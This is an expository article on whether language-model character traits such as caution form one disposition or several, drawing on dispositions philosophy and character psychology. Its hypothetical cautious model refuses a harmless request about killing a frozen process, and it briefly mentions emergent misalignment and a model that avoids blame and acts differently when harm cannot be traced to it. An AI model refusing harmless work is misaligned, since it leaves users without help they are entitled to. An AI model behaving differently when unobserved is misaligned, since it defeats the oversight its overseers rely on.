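# Multi-Track Dispositions and the Unity of Character Traits in Language Models

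## What it means to ask whether a model's trait is one thing

People who build and test language models often describe them with words for human character, such as "helpful", "cautious" or "sycophantic". Each word ascribes a trait, a lasting disposition of character, but it may refer to one property of the model or to several unrelated properties that share a label. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the model or predict what it will do. Most of the terms for asking clearly whether a trait is one property or several come from the philosophy of dispositions, particularly the work of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

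### Dispositions, tracks and bases

A glass's fragility is a disposition, which is a property of being such as to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, here to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that a glass doesn't have to do anything to be fragile, and many fragile glasses never break. Philosophers call the circumstance that triggers a disposition its stimulus and the resulting behaviour its manifestation. A track is a pairing of one kind of stimulus with one kind of manifestation, so breaking when struck is one track of the glass's fragility.

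Defining a disposition by its track runs into two counterexamples, both of which carry over fairly directly to language models. On this definition, a thing is disposed to break when struck just in case it would break if someone struck it. But a glass inside thick packing material still seems fragile, although it would survive a blow, because the packing masks the disposition. David Lewis described the reverse case, in which a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a Hater of Styrofoam within earshot tears the dish apart on hearing it. The dish would break if struck, yet it seems to have no disposition to do so, only the appearance of one created by the Hater. (Some philosophers reject these verdicts and keep the simple definition.) Similarly, if a company puts a keyword filter in front of a reckless model, users will see the system refuse dangerous requests even though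 the model had nothing to do with the refusals. An instruction never to add caveats acts like the packing, because it can stop a model from flagging doubts it would otherwise have flagged.

The glass breaks because of how its atoms are bonded. This bonding is the causal basis of its fragility, or basis for short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's 1982 definition of the basis as the property that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. For dispositions that work by chance, the basis and the stimulus need only suffice for the relevant chance of the manifestation. Two things can share a disposition but have different bases. A house of cards is also fragile, but not because of bonds like those in glass.

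### Ryle's account of traits

Ryle is best known for *The Concept of Mind* (1949), in which he attacks the idea that a person's intelligent acts are accompanied by a second, hidden set of acts, the work of a "ghost in the machine". He argues that much of what people say about minds describes what someone can do or is inclined to do. This has given him a reputation as a behaviourist, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* treats as a misreading.

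Ryle starts with simple cases. To be brittle, for glass, is to be liable to fly into fragments under certain conditions. To be a smoker is to be liable to fill, light and draw on a pipe when not eating, sleeping, lecturing or attending a funeral. These are single-track dispositions because one "if this, then that" statement adequately describes each. Even the glass may be less simple, since a blow, a fall or a high note can break it. *Multi-track dispositions* (Vetter, 2013) proposes a test by which fragility is not single-track.

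The easy cases mislead, Ryle thinks, when philosophers take them as the pattern for all the rest. A hard object resists deformation, but it also gives out a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who bumps into it, and makes resilient objects bounce off it. To unpack what it means for an animal to be gregarious would take an infinite series of if-then statements. Most of the dispositions that make up a person's mind and character are of this sort, with exercises that are "indefinitely-heterogeneous". Ryle's illustration is the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*. To show her particular kind of pride, Jane Austen had to show what she did, said, thought and felt in a thousand different situations, because no sentence of the form "she tends to do this whenever that happens" would have captured it. Such a disposition is multi-track: no single if-then statement describes it adequately. (Honesty is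 not one of Ryle's examples here. It turns up much later in the book, as the disposition "to abstain from insincerity".)

The difference shows up roughly in grammar. A cigarette-smoker is sometimes smoking a cigarette, but a solicitor is never "solicitoring", only drafting a will or defending a client. Someone who expected one characteristic act for every dispositional word might conclude that the solicitoring happens out of sight, and Ryle thinks theorists of mind have made this mistake about knowing and believing. Anyone looking inside a language model for a single act of being cautious risks the same mistake. They can still look for a basis for the caution, since the basis of a disposition need not be an act, just as the atomic structure of glass is not an act of breaking.

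Ryle also distinguishes habits from intelligent capacities. Drill produces habits, in which each performance replicates the ones before it. Training, in Ryle's sense, produces capacities that keep adjusting to new circumstances. In Ryle's example, a careful driver has not foreseen the runaway donkey, "yet he is not unprepared for it". Readiness for cases that nobody rehearsed is therefore a useful sign that a trait is more than a stock of rehearsed responses.

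Ryle gives a fairly definite account of what holds such varied exercises together in the case of beliefs. Someone who believes the ice is thin skates warily, warns other people, shudders, and objects when told that it will hold. A description of each of these would include the phrase "thin ice", so they "hang together on a common propositional hook". Ryle treats vanity similarly. Whenever the vain man sees a chance of winning admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them, so his acts share an aim even though they vary without limit.

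Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, objects that Ryle conflates traits with motives. A person can boast out of vanity once without being vain, and a vain person can sometimes act out of character. The objection seems right, so a single refusal is not enough evidence that a model is cautious, nor is a single reckless answer enough to show that it lacks caution.

The next step is to ask what causes a disposition, a question Ryle would have had little patience for. On Ryle's view, to ascribe a disposition is to issue an "inference-ticket", a licence to predict and explain what the thing will do, and to do this we investigate its capacities and inclinations rather than causes. That was sensible for someone studying how people talked about one another in 1949. But researchers can inspect and alter the inside of a language model, so the causal question is hard to avoid.

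### Weights, activations and directions

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text. The procedure turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which uses its own weights to compute new lists from the old ones. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The program picks a word or fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the procedure again.

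Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps so that the model predicts its training text better and, at later stages, so that its answers earn higher scores. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Outside training, the weights stay the same whatever anyone types, but the activations are different for every text.

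At any one layer, the activations for a given word form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which is to say a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space that stands for some feature, such as a topic, a tone or possibly a trait. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) describes a common way to find one. The researchers built seven sets of 200 contrasting pairs of prompts, six for the broad traits of a human personality model called HEXACO and one for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. For each trait they collected activations from prompts designed to bring it out strongly and from prompts designed to bring it out weakly, and computed the direction from the two collections. In the simplest version of this method the direction is a difference of averages:

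d = (average activation on high-trait prompts) − (average activation on low-trait prompts)

Steering means changing the model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction d in its activations while the model runs. The researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with h + αd, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes against the trait. Steering does not change the weights, so its effect stops when the researcher stops applying it.

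The weights are the natural place to look for the basis of a model's trait. They persist when the model is idle, just as a glass keeps its structure in the cupboard, and they are the same in every conversation. They also fit the version of Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's definition that allows for chance, because the weights and the text together fix the probability of each possible next word. Saying that a trait has one basis then means that a single feature of the weights is responsible for all of its tracks, though that feature need not be in one place.

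Some evidence suggests that shared weights bring shared dispositions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights plus the particular text they are processing. In tests on two models, Gemma 12b and DeepSeek 3.2, an observer with evidence from one instance could usually predict, with some success, the probabilities that another instance of the same model would state. That result concerns beliefs, whereas *EigenBench* (2025) comes closer to character. It tested five models, each with the same five short instructions. Four instructions gave the model a persona (utilitarian, taoist, empathetic or corporate), and one was neutral. *EigenBench* computed a "trust score" for each of the 25 combinations. The instruction accounted for 79% of the variation in the scores and the underlying model for 21%.

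The 21% figure depends on the choice of instructions, and the model's share would presumably have been larger with milder ones. The other 79% also depends on the weights. When a model turns corporate after being told to, the instruction is part of the stimulus, and the weights make the model respond to it that way.

A more serious doubt is whether a model is the right thing to have a character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on which part of an AI system might count as an individual, reports that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate, partly because one model behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. *Where is the Mind?* itself favours the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs on a single conversation. Even if that is right about minds, traits need not belong to conversations. A disposition can depend on context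 and still belong to the model, provided the context is included in the "if" part of the statement that describes it. Chalmers's objection still has some force, because the more context that statement needs, the less it looks like a description of a character.

### A cautious model

Suppose that a company releases a model and its users agree in calling it cautious. They have noticed four things:

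- If a user asks for help with something dangerous, such as making a nerve agent, the model declines.
- If the model gives a fact it is unsure of, such as the date of a minor battle, it flags the doubt.
- If its next action is irreversible, such as deleting a folder with no backup, it asks first.
- If a user makes a harmless request that looks dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, it refuses.

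The company is happy with the first three tracks and would like to train the last one away without also making the model more willing to help with the nerve agent. That should be easy if the four tracks only share a name, but it may not be possible if they are exercises of one disposition with one basis.

Having one name for a trait doesn't establish whether it is one thing. People call a car reliable because it starts on cold mornings and stops when the driver brakes, but the battery and the brake pads are separate parts, and a mechanic can replace one without touching the other. Counting a model's cautious acts doesn't establish whether its caution is one trait either. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) infers traits from what a model writes and does, step by step, and sorts each act under one of 46 headings. A record like that can establish that a model often asks before acting,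 but a model with four separate habits could produce the same record as a model with one trait.

The four tracks could be one trait in several other ways. They might correlate across models, so that a model high on one is usually high on the rest. The thought "this could do harm" might be part of the explanation of each, as the belief that the ice is thin is in Ryle's example. Or the tracks might have a common basis in the weights, in which case fine-tuning that changed one would tend to change the others. One of these can hold without the others. For example, training that rewarded all four behaviours would make them correlate across models even if each had its own basis. The tracks might also be only partly unified, with both kinds of refusal depending on a shared sensitivity to alarming words and the flagging of doubtful facts depending on something else.

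There are four main views of what a word like "cautious" refers to in a model. The first is that the model has a single character that changes as a whole. Its defenders cite emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. The second is that each track is a narrow habit the model learned from its own set of examples, and "caution" is a convenient name for the collection. The third is a hierarchical view, borrowed from personality psychology, in which narrow traits fall under a few broad factors, so the tracks are loosely linked. The fourth is that the trait's unity lies in the pattern of behaviour, regardless of what the weights contain.

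Daniel Dennett has a good example in favour of that last view, which can sound like a way of dodging the question. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* describes a bank balance as a multi-track disposition of the bank to honour a customer's commitments up to a certain sum, charge for the account at a certain rate, and pay out cash from its machines on demand. The balance is real, though nobody expects to find it in a particular place in the bank.

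## When many tracks make one disposition

Metaphysicians disagree about whether one disposition can have many tracks. Some hold that only single-track dispositions exist, and that a word like "fragile" or "cautious" is shorthand for a large collection of them. Others hold that a single disposition can show itself in endlessly many ways, as Ryle thought pride did. Both sides need a criterion for when one if-then statement is enough to describe a disposition, and Vetter has given an exact one.

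### Vetter's two conditions

Take a disposition D and a statement of the form "if x were in situation S, x would do M". According to Vetter, the statement describes D adequately only if it meets two conditions:

1. Everything that has D would do M if it were in S, leaving aside masks and other interference.
2. Whenever a thing manifests D, it does M, and it is or has been in S.

The first condition is that the statement applies to the right things, and the second is that it covers the right events. A disposition is multi-track if no single statement meets both conditions.

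Fragility is an easy case, and not only because there are several ways to break a glass. An old parchment may break at a touch, and a wooden chair may split when its owner moves it to a colder room. Someone who wants a single statement could pick one trigger, such as a hammer blow. Presumably every fragile thing would break if hit with a hammer, so the statement meets the first condition. But it fails the second, because by that statement the parchment that breaks at a touch has not manifested its fragility, since nobody hit it with a hammer.

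The alternative is to lump the triggers together. If a thing counts as "stressed" when any of them acts on it, the statement becomes "if x were stressed, x would break". That covers all the right breakages, but it is false of many fragile things. A vase that someone carries into a colder room is stressed in this sense but doesn't break. The allowance for interference doesn't help, because nothing interfered with the change in temperature the way packing material interferes with a blow.

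The standard account of such statements explains the failure. On this account, "if A happened, C would happen" is true when C happens in all the possible situations that contain A and otherwise differ least from the actual one. The nearest situations in which somebody stresses the vase may include some in which they only carry it to another room. Vetter adds that this may be precisely because people know that hitting the vase would break it, so they take more care not to.

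### A vase that breaks at five newtons

Philosophers have often tried to avoid this trouble by naming the trigger. The disposition to break if struck looks single-track, since striking is its only trigger. Vetter argues that even this disposition has infinitely many tracks, because a blow can have any force.

Vetter imagines a vase called Ming that breaks under a blow of 5 newtons or more and survives anything lighter. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.) In the context Vetter chooses, people call a thing fragile if the least force that breaks it lies between 0.1 and 10 newtons. "If someone struck x, x would break" is false of Ming, since a 2-newton tap does nothing to it. So the statement needs a threshold:

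If someone struck x with a force of at least n newtons, x would break.

If n is 0.1, the statement is true only of the most delicate things. Ming is fragile but survives a 2-newton tap, which is a blow of at least 0.1 newtons, so the first condition fails.

If n is 10, the statement is true of every fragile thing. But suppose someone strikes Ming with 8 newtons and it shatters. Surely it has manifested its fragility, yet on this proposal it hasn't, because the blow fell short of 10. The proposal fails the second condition because it counts only breakages from heavier blows, which are the wrong ones to count.

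The middle value, a threshold of 5 newtons, suits Ming but fails both conditions when applied to other fragile vases. Meissen is more delicate and breaks at 1 newton, so the statement doesn't cover its breaking under a 2-newton blow. Amphora is slightly tougher than Ming and survives a 5-newton blow, so the statement is false of it.

Setting an upper limit doesn't help either. "If someone struck x with at most 10 newtons, x would break" is false of Ming because of the same 2-newton tap, and so is the version with a range from 0.1 to 10 newtons. A disposition with an exact trigger does pass, such as the disposition to break if struck with exactly 8.35 newtons, but people rarely have reason to mention one. Nearly all the dispositions people mention have triggers that come in degrees. For example, one can immerse sugar in more or less water, or provoke an irascible person more or less fiercely.

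The statement "x would break if someone struck it hard enough to break it" gives each vase its own threshold, but it is true of a concrete block as well as all three vases. To exclude the block, we have to add that the force needed is no more than 10 newtons. This specifies where the breaking point lies and doesn't add another "if". The disposition to break if struck is therefore multi-track in Vetter's sense, because no single if-then statement captures it, but it still has quite a short description.

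### The same argument for caution

Danger also comes in degrees. Suppose experts rate the danger of requests from 0 to 100, and people call a model cautious if it starts refusing somewhere between 10 and 70. One such model refuses everything rated 40 or above. The statement "If a user made a request rated at least 10, the model would refuse" is false of this model, because it helps with a request rated 25. If the threshold in the statement is raised to 70, the statement is true of every cautious model, but this model's refusal of a request rated 55 no longer counts as an exercise of caution. If the threshold is 40, a stricter model's refusal of a request rated 20 doesn't count, and the statement is false of a laxer model that starts refusing at 60, even though that model is also cautious.

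Real requests are harder to handle than blows. Force is a single quantity, but the danger of a request depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how much the user needs help to cause it, and nobody has a formula that ranks every combination of these. Refusals also don't strictly follow danger. A model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process, though any expert would rate the danger near zero. And refusing is only part of caution, which also includes flagging doubtful facts and asking before deleting a folder.

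Some apparent tracks of one disposition are separate dispositions that share a name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding that being poisonous is multi-track because a substance can poison humans, dogs or birds. "Poisonous" refers to different dispositions in different contexts. Similarly, a hospital and a software company may both ask for a cautious model but have different dispositions in mind. Anyone counting the tracks of caution should fix the context first, as Vetter does with fragility.

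Caution is clearly multi-track even with the context fixed, but that is not evidence that it is a mere collection of dispositions. If the disposition to break when struck has infinitely many tracks, then we learn almost nothing about whether a trait is one thing by finding that it has many tracks.

The argument bears on how to measure a trait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of fully specific cases of striking. The higher the proportion, the stronger the disposition. A test that reports the share of dangerous requests a model refuses measures caution in much the same way, and it has the same main difficulty, which is that there are infinitely many cases and no obvious way to weight them. If one company filled its test with requests about nerve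 agents and another with requests about lock-picking, they would get different figures for the same model.

### The case for several dispositions

Dispositionalists, who think that dispositions are among the basic properties of the world, have to decide how to treat dispositions with many tracks. If the nature of a disposition lies in its if-then statements, then the disposition to break under exactly 8.35 newtons is as simple as a disposition can be, and fragility seems to be made up of infinitely many such dispositions. Vetter distinguishes two conclusions that dispositionalists have drawn. Brian Ellis seems to accept the austere one, that only single-track dispositions exist and "fragile" is a general term for many of them. Alexander Bird accepts the more liberal one, that fragility is also a disposition, but the single-track ones are more fundamental and provide the explanations.

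Bird wants each basic property to have one stimulus and one manifestation because, as Vetter (2012) explains in *Dispositional Essentialism and the Laws of Nature*, he wants laws of nature to follow from what properties are. If it is in the nature of negative charge to repel other negative charges, nothing else is needed to make it a law that negative charges repel one another. The law follows very directly when a property's nature amounts to a single if-then statement.

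E. J. Lowe goes further and denies that any power is multi-track. ("Power" is the usual word in this debate for a disposition that is one of the basic features of the world.) In *Powers*, Lowe starts from John Heil's example of an electron whose charge might dispose it both to repel other electrons and to attract positrons, which have the opposite charge. Lowe asks by what criterion these count as the same power. Perhaps the electron has two powers, and its charge is a further property that gives it both.

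Lowe has a different reply when the tracks differ only in degree. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, illustrates such cases with an example from Neil Williams. A rubber band can stretch by two, three or five centimetres and spring back, and it would be odd to credit it with a separate power for each distance. Lowe can agree, because the single description "stretches and returns" covers all of them. On that reading, the band has one power with one type of manifestation, so the power has only one track.

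These views give different results for a cautious model. For Ellis, "cautious" would be an umbrella term, and the only real dispositions would be very specific ones, such as the disposition to refuse one exact request. Bird could allow that caution exists but would look to the specific dispositions for explanations. On Lowe's view, caution is a single power if some description, such as "avoids doing harm", covers the tracks in the way that "stretches and returns" covers the rubber band. If none does, "cautious" refers to several powers.

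### The case for one disposition

Heil's best example is the roundness of a ball, which shapes the light that bounces off the ball, makes a concave dent in clay, and lets the ball roll. Heil counts this as one disposition with many kinds of manifestation. No useful description covers all three, except perhaps "does what round things do". But Lowe could reply that roundness is the basis of three dispositions rather than a disposition itself. The example shows that one property can be responsible for very different behaviour, but leaves open whether to count one disposition or three.

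Williams defends the view that the rubber band has a single power. Carruth quotes Williams as saying that responding differently to different stimuli "just is what it is to be a multi-track power". This answers the charge that multi-track powers are incoherent, but it is less help with deciding which responses belong to the same power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most metaphysicians nonetheless lean towards accepting multi-track dispositions.

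Vetter's argument from physics is stronger. Coulomb's law gives the force between two charges Q and q at a distance r:

F = k × Qq / r²

where k is a constant. The law concerns charge in general. Physicists don't treat the disposition to repel an electron at exactly 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres as a basic property and then collect such dispositions until they have enough to make up charge. If those specific dispositions came first, it would be a mystery why they all fit one formula. The handout Metaphysics of Entanglement's *Potentiality Chapter 2 (Vetter)*, on a chapter of Vetter's later book, makes the same point about explanation and adds one about economy: one disposition at the bottom is better than an infinity of them doing the same work.

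The argument from Coulomb's law applies to part of a model's caution. If a model's chance of refusing rises smoothly as requests get more dangerous, a single sensitivity to danger explains the pattern better than thousands of separate habits that happen to produce it. But no formula connects how often a model refuses dangerous requests with how often it flags doubtful dates, so the argument doesn't apply to tracks that differ in kind.

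Vetter also objects to inferring that a property is complicated because its description is. Suppose a thing is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. It is "bleen" if it is blue and observed before that date, or green and not observed before then. We can then describe green as "grue and observed before the date, or bleen and not". This description is complicated, but green is not a complicated property. Likewise, describing fragility may take infinitely many if-then statements only because they are a poor way to describe it.

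Vetter prefers to describe dispositions by what a thing can do. A fragile thing is one that can break easily. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "fragile" in nearly these terms, as "liable to break", without mentioning any trigger. On this view, the manifestation alone determines which disposition a thing has. The view also avoids the problem with Ming, because a "can" statement requires only that the vase break in some relevant case, while an if-then statement requires it to break in all the nearest cases in which someone strikes it. Vetter holds the vase's own structure fixed and varies everything around it, so that a vase in front of a bulldozer doesn't count as more fragile than an identical one wrapped in styrofoam.

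Defining a disposition by its manifestation alone works well for fragility, since fragile things all break. It works less well for character traits. A cautious model refuses, flags and asks, and these responses are no more alike than their triggers. Caution is also selective in a way that fragility isn't. A model that turned down requests at random could refuse as easily and as often as a cautious one, but nobody would call it cautious. One could build the selectivity into the manifestation, so that the model "declines because of the danger", but this brings the trigger back into the definition.

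Sungho Choi raises a more general objection in *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions* (2025). Vetter never addresses when two apparently unrelated dispositions are tracks of the same disposition, and Choi thinks this omission is devastating for Vetter's discussion. For example, we could call a thing "glassy" if it breaks when struck and lets light through when lit. Being glassy would count as multi-track because no single if-then statement describes it, yet it is obviously two dispositions combined. Vetter could reply that breaking and letting light through are different manifestations and so belong to different dispositions. But by the same reasoning, refusing and flagging would belong to different dispositions, and caution would by definition not be a single disposition. Choi's objection seems right about traits, and it amounts to Lowe's question about the electron.

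### One disposition, several bases

Perhaps the missing criterion is a shared basis, so that two tracks belong to one disposition when the same underlying structure is responsible for both. Ryle treated dispositional statements as inference-tickets and denied that they report any state of affairs. Mellor (2000), in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, finds this incredible. If one glass is fragile and another isn't, they must differ in some way even while both sit on the shelf. Mellor quotes A. J. Ayer's reply to Ryle that there would be no point in issuing the tickets if the trains didn't run.

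The difficulty is that one disposition can have several bases. In *Three theses about dispositions* (1982), Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued that dispositions have a causal basis, are distinct from that basis, and are not causally active. One of their arguments for distinctness starts from the fact that some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. If fragility were identical to both, the structure and the bonds would be identical to each other, which they aren't. So fragility must be something else. Prior and Jackson took it to be a second-order property, the property of having some property that makes a thing break when struck. Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023), in *Dispositions and Powers*, sympathise, noting that things other than opioids can also make people sleepy.

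Stephen Mumford disputes the argument. He replies that each instance of fragility can be identical to an instance of its basis, so that one glass's fragility is its weak bonds and another's is its irregular structure. On either view, two models from different companies could both be cautious because of entirely different features of their weights.

A single object can also have one disposition with two bases at once. J. L. Mackie's example was the absorbency of a piece of cloth, which can take water into its fibres and also hold it in the gaps between them. So a shared basis can't be what makes tracks belong to one disposition in general, even if it is a good reason for grouping them in a particular case.

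Mellor draws a more sceptical conclusion from the variety of bases. For Mellor, things that share a real property must resemble each other, and the real properties are the ones that occur in laws of nature. Fragility occurs in no law. It also can't be the property of having either this basis or that one, because such combinations don't make things alike. A hot thing and a cold thing both satisfy "hot or cold" without being similar in temperature. Mellor therefore denies that fragility is a real property, though its bases are, and accepts that many things are truly called fragile. Mellor also allows that a glass can break because it was fragile, and that this explanation and the one citing its molecular structure can both be correct.

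A property can have several bases and still be real, however, so that isn't what disqualifies fragility. Temperature is an example. In a gas, its basis is roughly the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules. Mellor counts temperature as real because it appears in the laws of thermodynamics and the gas laws. Having many tracks doesn't disqualify a property either. In Newton's physics, anything with mass m accelerates at f/m under a force f, and it also attracts another body of the same mass at distance r with a force proportional to m²/r². Mass is as real as anything in physics, even though resisting a push and pulling on distant objects are very different tracks.

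By this standard, we would vindicate caution by finding general regularities about it that hold across models with different bases. Mellor's standard may be too strict here, since psychology and engineering rely on many words that occur in no law of nature. But it does identify something worth wanting, a trait that supports predictions beyond the behaviour that led people to ascribe it.

Mellor also gives an example of a word that picks out different dispositions while keeping one meaning. Suppose a prefabricated bridge would break if the crew dropped it on the way to the site, but would easily withstand the vibration of traffic. It is fragile in one way and not in the other, though "fragile" means the same thing in both cases. Similarly, bravery may always involve doing or enduring something unpleasant or risky for what seems a good end, but a person can be brave in battle and not in bankruptcy.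 So even if "avoids doing harm" were an excellent definition of caution, a model could be cautious about chemistry and careless about deleting files.

### Three tests of unity

This reference draws on these arguments to suggest three tests of whether a set of tracks makes up one disposition. None of the philosophers above proposes the three together.

- **One explanation:** a single reason, aim or regularity accounts for all the tracks, well enough that someone who knew it could predict tracks nobody had listed.
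- **One basis:** a single feature of the thing is causally responsible for all the tracks.
- **Change together:** when something alters one track, the others alter with it.

Ryle's man on thin ice passes the first test because his belief about the ice explains both his warnings and his wary skating. Being glassy fails it because "breaks and lets light through" only repeats the list. The second test comes from the debate about bases. The third concerns changes within one thing, so a correlation across many different models is only indirect evidence that the test is met.

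Newtonian mass passes all three tests, but the tests often give different results. Mellor describes a sealed vessel containing gas and radiation at the same temperature. Warming the gas gives its molecules more energy, and the radiation then warms to match. The laws of thermodynamics explain why the two energies rise together, but the energies are distinct properties. The vessel therefore passes the first and third tests and fails the second.

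Two dispositions can fail the first test and pass the second, because they can have a common basis without a shared purpose or pattern. Suppose a house's kitchen light and doorbell run off one electrical circuit. Cutting the circuit stops both, but knowing about the light would give no one a reason to expect the doorbell. A model's refusals and its stiff, formal tone might be connected like this. The result of the third test depends on what one changes. A power cut stops both the light and the doorbell, whereas a burnt-out bulb leaves the doorbell working. So if fine-tuning removes a model's needless refusals and leaves its other refusals alone, the two kinds of refusal may still share a basis, because the training may have altered only the part they don't share.

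Which test matters most depends on the goal. A user who wants to predict how a cautious model will behave in an unfamiliar case needs one explanation. An engineer who wants to remove one track and keep the rest needs to know which tracks change together, and may not care why.

All three tests also depend on which tracks people have observed. Carruth points out that if powers are multi-track, two different powers could agree on almost every track and differ only under a highly unusual stimulus that nobody ever sees. A model that avoids harm and a model that avoids blame would both refuse to help with a nerve agent, and both would ask before deleting a folder. They would behave differently when they could do harm that nobody would trace back to them, and an ordinary test of caution is unlikely to include that case.

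## What psychology found about the unity of human character

The first large psychological study of whether honesty is one trait or several was *Studies in the nature of character* (1928), by Hugh Hartshorne, Mark May and colleagues. It covered about 11,000 American schoolchildren and ran to several volumes by 1930. If honesty is a single disposition that some children have more of than others, children who cheat in class should also be more likely to lie and steal.

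### Hartshorne and May's tests

The researchers gave children chances to be dishonest at no apparent risk. In one test, children answered questions in class, and the researchers secretly copied their answers. The children later marked their own papers with an answer key, and the researchers checked the papers against the copies for changed answers. In another test, children had to shut their eyes and make a pencil mark inside each of several small circles. This is so hard that a high score meant the child had peeped. Other tests let children exaggerate their results in an athletic contest, cheat at a party game, keep coins that came with a puzzle, or lie about getting help with work at home.

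Results agreed well when two tests were nearly the same. Copying from an answer key on one test correlated at nearly 0.8 with copying on a parallel test months later. A correlation of 1 means that a child's standing on one test exactly predicts their standing on the other, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. But tests of different kinds correlated at only about 0.2 on average. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 40% of those who are honest on the first.

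Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation", as the philosopher John Doris reports in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of the 2002 book *Lack of Character*. That conclusion seems too strong for their numbers. A difference between 60% and 40% is small, but we wouldn't expect it if the children had no general tendency.

### The dispute over situations and traits

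In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people behaved inconsistently on many traits besides honesty. For trait after trait, the correlation between people's behavior in one situation and their behavior in another was 0.3 or less. Decades later, he wrote that psychologists had been "looking in the wrong places" when they assumed that personality would show up as a stable ranking, with the same people near the top in every situation.

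Around 2000, Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, used this research to argue against theories of ethics that rely on character. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) opens with an experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin. They left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers but not others, then had someone drop a folder of papers in the caller's path. Fourteen of the 16 callers who found a dime helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who found none.

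According to Kupperman's *The indispensability of character* (2001), Harman relied mainly on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes a version in which 65% of participants kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level, because an experimenter told them to. When two authority figures gave contradictory orders, participants stopped almost at once.

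Harman suggested in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character, but in *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009) Harman denied that social psychology shows this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* notes. Doris argued only against robust traits, which a person reliably displays across a wide variety of situations, including unfavourable ones. Doris proposed that people instead have "local" traits, which are stable but very narrow. For example, someone might reliably help after finding a dime and reliably not help after finding none. Such a trait is close to a single-track disposition, and on this view a personality is a large and fragmented collection of these traits.

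The telephone experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, partly because later researchers had trouble replicating it. Even if a dime makes everybody more helpful, the kindest callers could still be the kindest with or without it. Isen and Levin couldn't check this because they observed each caller only once. Their experiment is about how easily circumstances overcome a trait, not whether the trait is one thing. Hartshorne and May tested the same children in several ways, so their results are better evidence about unity.

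The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar explains those results differently. She argues that people can be consistent with their own values and plans while looking inconsistent to an observer. A child who cheats at a party game but never in an exam may think that party games don't matter, and so may not see both as tests of honesty, as the researchers did. This would be unity of Ryle's kind, since one belief would explain both the cheating and the restraint. Kamtekar's explanation works well for some cases but poorly for others, such as the people who walked past the scattered papers, since nobody would defend doing that by saying that the coin return was empty.

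### Averaging over many occasions

Seymour Epstein gave the best-known reply from within psychology. In studies published in 1979, Epstein collected daily records of people's feelings and behaviour. One day's record predicted another's poorly, but an average over many days predicted the average over many other days well. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, credit Epstein with showing this for several kinds of response. Single occasions are unreliable because many passing influences affect each one, and averaging cancels much of that effect.

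The arithmetic is older than the dispute. Take ten tests of honesty, scaled so that the scores on each have a variance of 1, and suppose that every two of them correlate at 0.2. The variance of a child's total score is 10 from the tests themselves plus 0.2 for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different tests, which makes 28. Now give the children ten more tests of the same sort. The covariance of the two totals, which measures how far they vary together, is 0.2 for each of the 100 ways of pairing an old test with a new one, which makes 20. The correlation between the two totals is therefore 20/28, or 0.71. For k tests that correlate at r, the same steps give the Spearman–Brown formula:

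R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

R is the reliability of the total score, the correlation we should expect between it and the total on another set of tests of the same kind. With twenty tests, R is 4/4.8, or 0.83. So the total can rank children quite dependably by their overall honesty, even though Hartshorne and May's correlations between tests look weak.

A child's total on ten tests is not enough to predict what the child will do next. Its correlation with one further test is 2/√28, or about 0.38, and adding more tests cannot raise it above √0.2, or about 0.45. Epstein's claim about averages and Mischel's claim about single acts are therefore both correct.

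It also matters whether one averages over times or situations. Diener and Larsen distinguish stability, which is agreement between periods of time, from consistency, which is agreement between situations. A teacher could learn a lot from twenty spelling tests about who will cheat on the next twenty, but perhaps very little about who steals.

A high reliability also doesn't show that the tests have a common cause, since the formula uses only the number of tests and their correlations. Godfrey Thomson made this point about intelligence tests in 1916, and it also applies to honesty. Suppose that a hundred small, unrelated influences affect children's honesty, such as a fear of one teacher or a dislike of losing at games, and that each test depends equally on a random 20 of them. Two tests then share an average of four influences, so their average correlation is 4/20, or 0.2. Ten such tests give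 a total with a reliability of about 0.71, as before, so the total is a useful measure even though almost certainly no single influence affects all ten tests.

### Habits, facets and the Big Five

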